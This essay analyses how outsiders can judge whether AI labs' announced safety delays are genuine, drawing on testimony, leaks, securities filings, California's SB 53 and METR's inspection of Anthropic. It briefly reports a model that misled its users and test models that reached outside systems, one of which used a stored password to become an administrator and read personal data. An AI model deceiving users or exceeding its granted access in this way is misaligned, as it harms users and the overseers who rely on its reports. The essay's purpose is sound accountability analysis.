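Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than the September pause, since it gave up a flagship release that customers would have paid for, days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. OpenAI could also expect less praise, because it confirmed the decision only when the Wall Street Journal reported it and may not have planned to announce it at all. Both facts make the decision a more convincing signal than the pause. But the model misled its users, so it might have sold badly or driven customers away. If OpenAI expected that, the decision cost it much less than giving up a flagship release normally would.

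## Leaks, testimony, filings and outside inspectors

A company can write almost anything in a press release about a delay, and it rarely pays for what it leaves out. Other sources come from people who risk punishment for lying, who saw inside the company, or who wrote before anybody was arguing about the delay. An outsider can grade them with four questions:

- **Access:** did the source see the decision or only hear about it?
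- **Penalty:** what happens to the source if the statement is false?
- **Interest:** who gains if people believe it?
- **Timing:** did the source make the statement before the dispute began?

| Source | Access | Penalty for falsehood | Usual interest | Before the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Full | Small | Making the company look good | No |
| Sworn testimony | Often direct, but from memory | Prosecution for perjury | Varies with the witness | Rarely |
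| Leak or former employee | Partial | Loss of job or reputation, if identified | Often a grievance | Sometimes |
| Prospectus | Full | Lawsuits by investors | Selling shares without being sued | Sometimes |
| Internal document | Full | None | Getting the work done | Usually |
| Outside inspector | Whatever the company allows | Loss of reputation | Being invited back | Often |

Internal documents are the best source on these questions, but they rarely become public except through a lawsuit or a leak. Every other source is weak on at least one of the four, so agreement between two sources with different weaknesses is stronger evidence than agreement among several with the same weakness.

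### Sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

The best sworn evidence about release decisions comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company in 2024. He accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in spring 2026. Some of the evidence concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models before release. A safety delay would normally start with a review like this, so attempts to avoid it show how willing the company was to wait.

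Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most specific account in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

Murati is a direct witness to what Altman told her, but only the lawyers could confirm what they had told him. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reported that the company's top lawyer, when Murati asked him, denied saying what Altman had claimed. Hagey published a year before the trial, so Murati can't have invented the story for Musk's lawyers. But the two accounts may not be independent, since Hagey could have got hers from Murati or someone close to her.

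The same problem affects other witnesses against Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, from Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and from Helen Toner, the former board member. Sutskever had said in an earlier deposition that many of the screenshots in his 2023 memo to the board came from Murati. Three witnesses who rely partly on one person's files provide weaker evidence than three independent witnesses.

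Murati also has an interest in the outcome, because she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. The threat of a perjury charge discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes about events in 2023. Even if her testimony is entirely accurate, it shows only that Altman tried to avoid a review, not that the model was released without one.

A test in India is the clearer case of a launch that bypassed the board. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 there in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft told the newspaper that the test had not used an OpenAI model. The test came up again at the trial, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* treats the deployment as established and lists it among the red flags that led OpenAI's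 board to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that several of the last witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. One of them, OpenAI's "chief futurist", testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to safety. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had testified about safety, conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Musk had an interest in the outcome too, because a victory could have hindered a competitor of xAI, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out.

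The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (AP, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). The jury could find for OpenAI without deciding whether any model had skipped its review, so the verdict doesn't mean that the jurors disbelieved Murati.

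All of this happened before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The testimony is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's chief executive would then have accepted a delay just to complete a review. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, when the company had different rules and stopped work on its most valuable models.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Leaks about the release contradicted the company's account, and some of their claims can be checked. That July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date the company had already chosen. One unnamed employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged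 that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The best confirmation of the haste came from a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. This person told the Post that the company had squeezed the tests into a single week, but also that the team had completed them and that OpenAI was rethinking the process. This account of the rush carries more weight than a critic's would, because the person was defending the company's work and had reason to play down the rush.

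OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o on August 8, 87 days after the launch. According to the card, outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June, so some of the testing came after release, although the later stages covered voice features that few customers had yet received. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, a level at which its framework allowed release.

A more serious charge remains unconfirmed. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the work, reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days with no time to check their results. They also said an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If so, the company should have held the model back. The published rating of "medium" conflicts with this, and without the earlier analysis an outsider can't tell whether the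 staff were mistaken or OpenAI revised its result.

The insiders were therefore right about the rush, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI released a model its own rules would have stopped.

One complaint from someone who worked on the tests is weak evidence of a bad process. Suppose 40 people worked on them and each had a 5 percent chance of thinking the process unacceptable even if it was sound. The chance that at least one would think so is 87 percent, so a reporter who looks hard enough will usually find a critic. Complaints are much more informative when they contain details that the company later has to confirm, as with the single week.

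Silence from former employees is also weak evidence. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the practice. Former employees who said nothing about GPT-4o before then may have had no complaint, or they may have stood to lose a lot of money by speaking.

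With GPT-4o, OpenAI kept the launch date fixed and made the testing fit around it, which is the reverse of a safety delay. When a lab that has done this says that testing moved a date, an outsider should want more evidence than its word. But leaks can also support a company's explanation, as when one described GPT-6.1 Astra's unsafe behaviour before OpenAI had commented.

### What investors can sue over

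Investors can sue over a prospectus on terms that don't apply to an essay or an interview. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares sold through the prospectus can claim damages if it misstated a material fact (one that would matter to a reasonable investor) or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks' lawyers have good reason to ask for proof of what the company writes.

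Suppose a lab sells 100 million shares at $50 and says in its prospectus that it postponed a model to improve safety. Months later a newspaper discovers that the training run had failed, and the share price falls to $40. Buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion, though the lab could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had another cause. Critics of safety delays suspect labs of passing off technical failures as caution, and a lab would run a very large risk by doing so in a prospectus.

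This protection is limited, since a six-week slip in an internal schedule may not be material. Motives are also hard to disprove, especially when a lab had several, so a court can more easily establish that a date moved than why it moved.

The risk section is less reliable because companies have a legal incentive to include too much. The US securities regulator requires a company to describe the main factors that make its shares risky. Investors may sue if the company is hit by a danger it hadn't mentioned, but nobody sues over a warning about something that never happened, so lawyers keep adding warnings. When a lab writes that safety work "could" slow it down, it is mostly protecting itself, and the sentence is very weak evidence that anything has slowed down.

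A statement in a filing about something that has already happened is much stronger evidence than a general warning. Courts can treat a vague warning as misleading if the danger has already materialised. In 2021, a US appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had kept referring them to its general warnings after it found a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic's S-1 contains both a general warning about slower progress and a statement that the company had delayed pretraining.

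An outsider can also find out when a company added a sentence to its prospectus by comparing drafts, because a company that submits drafts confidentially must make them public before it begins marketing the shares. The regulator also publishes its letters to the company and the replies some weeks after it approves the sale. If the regulator's staff asked why a model was late, the replies will include the company's answer.

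### What California's SB 53 adds

California extended some of this liability to what labs tell the public with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

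A large lab that falsely claimed "our framework required this delay" would therefore probably break the law, but "we wanted another month to be sure" is probably too vague to be a violation. Only the state attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a lab that loses $50 million in sales for every week of delay, the publicity and the demand for documents that a case would bring would matter more than the fine.

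SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A lab may not punish these employees for reporting certain dangers, or breaches of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on the report. Large labs must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are of limited help in a dispute over a delay, because the protected staff often don't know its cause. If a lab blames safety for a delay when its data centre is late, the best witness is the person who plans the chip deliveries, and SB 53 doesn't cover her unless she also works on safety risks. It also doesn't protect people who talk to journalists, though most public knowledge of disputed releases has come through the press. Other California laws protect employees more generally when they report a legal violation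 to the government, but a late data centre is not a violation.

California does receive some dated records from labs. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* summarised the bill in September 2025 as requiring labs to report security incidents within 15 days and to share internal assessments in confidence. Outsiders can't read the confidential material, but a lab that later claimed to have found a danger in June, for example, would have to consider whether that matched what it had told the state at the time.

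### What one company tells different audiences

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, 2026, lets outsiders compare what the company asks of legislators with what it says publicly. The leak is unusually well supported: Politico had the text and three sources who knew about the lobbying, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson confirming that the bill reflected a framework the company had published earlier in the year.

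The draft bill would let a judge halt a model only over an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud, as well as models that might kill only a few people.

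Anthropic had sounded much more urgent in public. A month earlier, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down, warning that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If the danger is that close, officials who must wait until a risk is imminent and then go to court will have very little time. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress.

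The three positions are compatible. A takeover of the internet would easily cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the draft covers models that escape control. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had forced it to suspend two models through an unpublished order that the company called a misunderstanding. That reason is self-interested, but it doesn't show that Amodei's warnings were insincere. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had done, though weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

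Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the draft bill's language mirrors California laws, including SB 53. But SB 53 uses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a lab must assess and disclose. The draft uses them to limit when the government may intervene, which protects the public much less.

Anthropic's positions on state law are harder to reconcile. CNA reports that in June the company wanted states to stay free to pass their own laws unless Congress enacted a strong federal one. The October draft would have overridden state rules, which fits that position only if the draft counts as strong. The override might also have replaced parts of SB 53 that help outsiders check a lab's statements, although the draft had its own whistleblower protections. The company later promised to revise the override.

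A draft bill makes no factual claims, so nobody can be punished for false statements in it. It shows what a company wants, or at least what it thinks it can get. Anthropic may have asked for less than it wanted because Congress has passed no federal AI law and the president opposes a slowdown. Even so, a company that gives the public a more alarming account than it gives legislators should expect outsiders to trust the public account a little less. The draft doesn't help explain any particular delay, since a lab can hold back its own models for safety while opposing a law that would require it to.

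### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Inspectors can examine evidence directly, while witnesses recall it from memory and filings summarise it. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

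According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the inspectors saw data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training, benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and forecasts for future ones. From these, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

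METR was asked to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not why Anthropic released or held back a model, and its conclusions don't address that second question. Yet much of what it saw would help to answer it. Scores for unreleased models would help show whether a delayed model was simply weak, compute records would help in checking a claimed or suspected chip shortage, and forecasts written before a delay could provide a baseline date. The inspectors were still working in the building on October 26, when the public S-1 disclosed the pretraining delay, but that doesn't mean they witnessed the decision to delay.

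Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was to avoid speeding up other developers with confidential information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

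Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a safety argument and may well be sincere, but it would also justify hiding almost everything an outsider needs to judge a delay, including training schedules, chip capacity and the scores of unfinished models.

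One argument for trusting METR is its willingness to contradict its host. In August Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

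The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lab that treats a borderline result as "not yet" crossing a threshold can avoid or postpone whatever its rules require above it. Outsiders learned that this result was borderline only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

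METR has a modest interest in staying on good terms with AI labs. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access and free use of their models. It also needs labs to keep inviting it, which could make it more lenient. Anthropic's draft bill would have allowed labs to pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, which would give evaluators a stronger reason to please the labs.

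McCandlish said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic promised to admit in September. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. Whether such evaluators can check the reason for a delay will depend more on their terms than on how many files they can open. They would need to see the planned release date and the discussion of the delay before the company announces anything, and to have the right to contradict the announcement without the company's permission.

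Outside evaluators would not need to publish any secrets. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely even though Anthropic had blacked out most of the evidence behind them. Under the same terms, an evaluator could report whether the internal record supported the company's stated reason for a delay without disclosing chip counts or benchmark scores.

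## Weighing the evidence: Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Amodei's essay of November 30 reports three delays, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from Anthropic. This makes the case hard to judge, but a good one for trying out the whole procedure.

Amodei spends most of the essay on a proposed federal law and presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards it. He wants Congress to slow the industry down, though he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delays support his argument that a company can slow down and survive, so he had a reason to make them sound large.

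### Three delays that became one

Amodei describes three decisions:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which pushed back some launches.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

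Many news reports merged these decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote that the company was slowing the release of its next model and cited the training delay as evidence. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic had delayed a model's public release and limited employees' use of it, giving researchers six more weeks. But staff can't use a model that hasn't begun pretraining, so the six weeks and the limit on staff must concern different models. In the sentences Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no length for either the release hold or the limit on staff. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes the decisions.

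Anyone relying on the merged version would expect a new model in January, but Anthropic has said only that it will start training one then. Customers would normally wait months after that for the release.

Amodei gave fairly specific reasons for the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying that the company delayed pretraining "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The word "primarily" leaves room for other reasons. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that neither a security incident nor a credible concern of one led to the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary.

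Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report, lists cleaning the pretraining data and setting up highly restricted computing clusters among Anthropic's tasks. Both belong before pretraining. A lab can't easily remove bad material from a model that has already learned from it, and it has to secure its computers before the run begins because a partly trained model is already worth stealing. Anthropic postponed pretraining, which is the step this work should delay.

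However, protecting the weights serves both safety and commercial aims. A thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards, and would also have Anthropic's most valuable product. Even a completely honest account of the delay would leave open how much each aim influenced the decision. This doubt applies less to the alignment work, though a better-behaved model also sells better.

### What Anthropic had already told investors

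In its S-1 of October 26, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes this as a training pause of over a month that had already ended. If it had, there were two delays. A single delay is more likely, because six weeks is "more than a month" and no report mentions an earlier run that started late.

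The filing came before the deadline passed. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original start fell between November 20 and 30 and the new one falls between January 1 and 11. Anthropic would then have told investors about the delay 25 to 35 days before the original date. A longer delay could put that date earlier in November, but still after the filing. So the company wasn't explaining a deadline it had already missed, although its engineers could have known in October that they were running late.

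The November date itself is weaker evidence, since Anthropic first gave it in the essay that withdrew it.

Anthropic's stated reasons also changed slightly. It cited only theft of the weights in its filing to investors, but in the essay it gave alignment as a reason too. It may have left alignment out of the filing for brevity, or added it to the essay because safety advocates care more about it than about theft. The evidence is therefore better for the security reason than for the alignment reason.

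CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages concern risks, and that Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says such long lists are common. The sentence about pretraining deserves more weight than most of the listed risks because it reports a decision the company had already made. Anthropic was also clearly not limiting the filing to facts that made it look good. It admitted that four of its models had reached real outside systems during tests, and that one had used a stored password to become an administrator and read someone's personal data.

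The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Amodei writes in a footnote that smaller experiments have continued and will let the company recover "some (but far from all)" of the time. If it recovers two weeks and its closest rival is three months behind, it loses about 30 percent of its lead instead of 46 percent. Amodei deserves some credit for volunteering this, since it weakens his claim that six weeks is "very substantial".

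### Staff who changed jobs

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams that build and run its models. Nolan reports that they will stay there indefinitely. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, and Constantin notes that they include several of the most senior people working on the models' abilities.

Anthropic had made a similar move before the delay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that about 150 product engineers had joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, while researchers who worked on pretraining took on security tasks. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic was assigning people to this problem before it had a delay to explain and before its shares were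 on sale.

These transfers count against the idea that the new model itself had problems. A lab whose pretraining plans have gone wrong needs its pretraining experts, and Anthropic moved some of them to other work. But Anthropic is the only source for the transfers, and outsiders don't know what the transferred staff do each day.

### Two holds without a date

The release hold is harder to check because Amodei does not name a model or an original launch date. He writes that Anthropic found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

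Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale on November 9, 21 days before the essay. Critics see this as proof that nothing was on hold, but Amodei's wording also fits a hold that began after that launch or one that covers only models more capable than Fable 5.2. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic product manager Dianne Na Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

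Freedom Bunker also repeats a claim by unnamed people that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. If that is true, Anthropic has a model it could be holding back, but a second-hand account of an anonymous source adds very little evidence.

Amodei's claim about the limit on internal use is the hardest for outsiders to check, because he doesn't name the model or give any dates. It is consistent with the company's other rules on internal use, but there is little other evidence for it. The rest of this assessment therefore covers the pretraining delay.

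### The share price

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher on November 30. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Scripps News reports that the company is worth about $1.3 trillion, so the day's gain was roughly $200 billion.

This doesn't prove that the delay was good business, because the MSCI index change obliged index funds to buy the shares by that day's close. Nolan also reports a rumour over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hasn't confirmed it and some experts think it's overblown, but it might have excited some investors.

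More importantly, the pretraining delay had been public since October 26, when Anthropic had no listed shares, so no event study can isolate investors' first reaction to it. The November rise can show at most how they reacted to the rest of the essay, including the release hold and the proposed law. Had the shares fallen instead, it would have been just as wrong for a defender to cite the fall as proof of sacrifice.

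### Late chips

A shortage of compute is probably the best rival explanation. Between May and October Anthropic agreed to rent a lot of capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it expected to have all of it in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). From then on it pays about $3.1 billion a month. A planner waiting for those chips would have scheduled a large training run to start in January, just after the last of them arrived.

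Anthropic is certainly trying to get more compute. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the company's commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts them at roughly $800 billion. The figures are compatible because, according to Yeni Safak, its total nearly doubles if it includes contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned.

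But the December delivery explains a delay only if the chips were late or Anthropic found it needed more of them than it had thought. If the company always expected the last chips in December and still planned to start in November, it evidently thought it could begin without them. None of the reports on the filing mentions a late delivery. Anthropic may also have needed some of the new chips for the restricted clusters, in which case the chip delivery and the security work would have been parts of the same project.

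Postponing the run also freed chips for six weeks. Anthropic could have used them to serve customers of the models it launched on November 9, which would have made the delay less expensive without being the reason for it.

### A model that wasn't ready

An X user quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its own schedule and rebranding the delay as moral restraint. Some evidence supports this. Yeni Safak reports that revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, and thezvi blames part of the slowdown on models that customers disliked. A company in that position might want to rethink how it trains its next model.

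Anthropic might equally want to train its next model as fast as possible. Over 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model means lost sales. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count.

Amodei's footnote slightly supports the critics. Labs use small experiments to improve their training method before a big run, so a lab with a poor method would also need to do the work that continued during the delay. Cleaning the pretraining data would make a model better as well as safer. The staff transfers weaken the critics' case, since a lab with a poor method would be unlikely to take senior researchers away from improving it.

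### Good press

A desire for publicity explains the essay better than it explains the delay. Anthropic first disclosed the delay among warnings to investors, where it was unlikely to attract praise, then gave the same facts much more prominence after its shares had begun trading. This may be partly because securities rules discourage a company from promoting itself while it is selling shares.

A subtler version of the charge, which deserves more attention, is that Anthropic may have delayed partly to keep its word. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The S-1 appeared 44 days later. After telling everyone to slow down, he would have looked foolish if Anthropic hadn't.

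The people whose reaction to the delay mattered most may have been Anthropic's own staff and others close to the company. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, according to Nolan, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that it was not a safe lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed. A delay might persuade worried staff to stay, a benefit that would not appear in press coverage. Safety concerns would then be influencing the company in a fairly ordinary way, through employees who hold them.

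thezvi's reading of the S-1 makes the delay a little more surprising. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down by itself and wanted the whole industry to do it together. Yet the same filing disclosed a delay that Anthropic had undertaken alone.

### Four kinds of test

Historians and political scientists face the same problem when they try to work out why a government acted. One of their methods is process tracing, which means checking for the evidence that each explanation should have left behind. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes four tests by how certain the evidence is if the explanation is true and how unlikely it is if the explanation is false.

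A straw in the wind is evidence that is slightly more likely if the explanation is true. A true explanation should nearly always pass a hoop test, so failing one is very damaging, but passing means little because false explanations often pass too. A smoking gun is evidence we would hardly ever see unless the explanation were true. Its absence proves little, since most true explanations don't leave one. A doubly decisive test combines the strengths of the hoop test and the smoking gun, so it can confirm or refute the explanation.

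Likelihood ratios show the difference. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate the four types.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if we find it | Ratio if we look and don't find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

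Passing a hoop test raises the odds about as much as passing a straw-in-the-wind test, but failing a hoop test cuts them to about an eighth of what they were.

The next table applies the tests to the explanation that security and alignment work was the decisive reason for the pretraining delay.

| Evidence | Kind of test | Effect on Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The work has to come before pretraining | Hoop | Passes |
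| Anthropic moved staff to the work | Hoop, and a little more because some came from pretraining | Passes, on the company's word |
| The S-1 disclosed the delay and a security reason before November | Stronger than a straw, weaker than a smoking gun | Supports it |
| Amodei called for a slowdown in September | Straw in the wind | Very slight support |
| The last SpaceXAI chips were due in December | Straw in the wind | Counts slightly against it |
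| Products shipped on November 9 | None, since they didn't depend on the new run | No effect |
| Shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30 | None | No effect |
| No outsider saw the original date | A smoking gun that nobody has found | Little effect |

Because a false filing carries legal risk, the S-1 is nearly conclusive evidence that a date moved, but it is much weaker evidence of why.

No evidence in the table is doubly decisive. An internal schedule with a November start would come close if there were also a dated message postponing the run for security work when enough chips were available.

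### From the evidence to a probability

We combine the evidence by converting a starting belief into odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratios, and converting the result back into a probability. The ratios below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

Suppose a reader judges that the S-1's disclosure was 2.5 times as likely if security was the decisive reason as if it wasn't. The same reader gives the staff transfers a ratio of 2, the timing of the chips a ratio of 0.8, and everything else a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 2.5 × 2 × 0.8, or 4.

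A sceptic who thinks labs usually present slipped schedules as caution might at first have given Anthropic's account a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives even odds, or 50 percent. Someone who already trusted Anthropic might have started at 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, and would end at 6 to 1, or 86 percent. They still disagree, but now more about how likely the account is than about whether it is likely.

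Multiplying the ratios is only valid if each item adds something new. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, including the S-1, the essay, the footnote, the September post about staff and the spokespeople's remarks. If a reader gave these five statements a ratio of 2 each, the product would be 32, enough to take the sceptic from 20 percent to 89. But a company that has settled on an account of its delay will repeat it everywhere, whether or not it is true. Once we have the first statement, the other four are almost certain under either explanation. The correct figure is therefore nearer 2 than 32, and a ratio of 2 takes the sceptic only to 33 percent.

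The number of news reports matters even less. WPXI carried the Associated Press, Scripps News carried CNN, and Slashdot reproduced TechCrunch, but all of them reported the same essay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) appeared on the day of the listing and only reported the prospectus again. Critics make the same mistake when they count every blog post pointing out that nobody saw the November date as separate evidence.

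The staff transfers are the doubtful item in the calculation. If the company's statement about them adds no evidence beyond its statement in the S-1, the combined ratio falls from 4 to 2. The sceptic would then give Anthropic's explanation a probability of 33 percent, and the trusting reader 75 percent. A fair assessment probably lies between these results and the earlier ones. The evidence makes Anthropic's explanation more likely, and somebody who began undecided should now favour it, but not by enough to call the critics unreasonable.

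The critics have a stronger case about how the delay will end. Tech Trenches points out that it lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, by a standard Anthropic sets itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a similar complaint about the labs' earlier pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic could have answered much of this objection by publishing the security criteria that must be met before pretraining starts, since it evidently had criteria for the teams it reassigned in the summer.

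### What could change the verdict by spring 2027

Several events in the following months should move these estimates:

- Anthropic extends the delay after the December chips have arrived, and names the unfinished security work. A chip shortage would then no longer explain the wait. If this were five times as likely under Anthropic's explanation as under its rivals, a reader at 50 percent would move to 83.
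- Pretraining starts in January although the restricted clusters are unfinished. This would be a failed hoop test, and the most damaging result for Anthropic short of a leak.
- The hold on general releases ends. New classifiers, with results for the old and new versions on the same test, would support the company. A launch within days of a rival's, without such results, would count against it.
- The reassigned researchers go back to building models. If they return in January whether or not the security work is done, the transfers were worth less as evidence than they seemed.
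- Anthropic publishes its first annual report, due by about the end of March if its financial year ends in December. It may show whether the SpaceXAI capacity arrived on time.
- The securities regulator releases its correspondence about the S-1, probably from mid-December, and the delay comes up in it.
- An embedded evaluator reports on the decision. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as having evaluators inside Anthropic, but TheZvi thinks the labs have not given them the full access they promised.
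- Somebody leaks a training schedule from before October. A planned start in November would confirm the baseline date, whereas a planned start in January would mean that there had been no delay at all.
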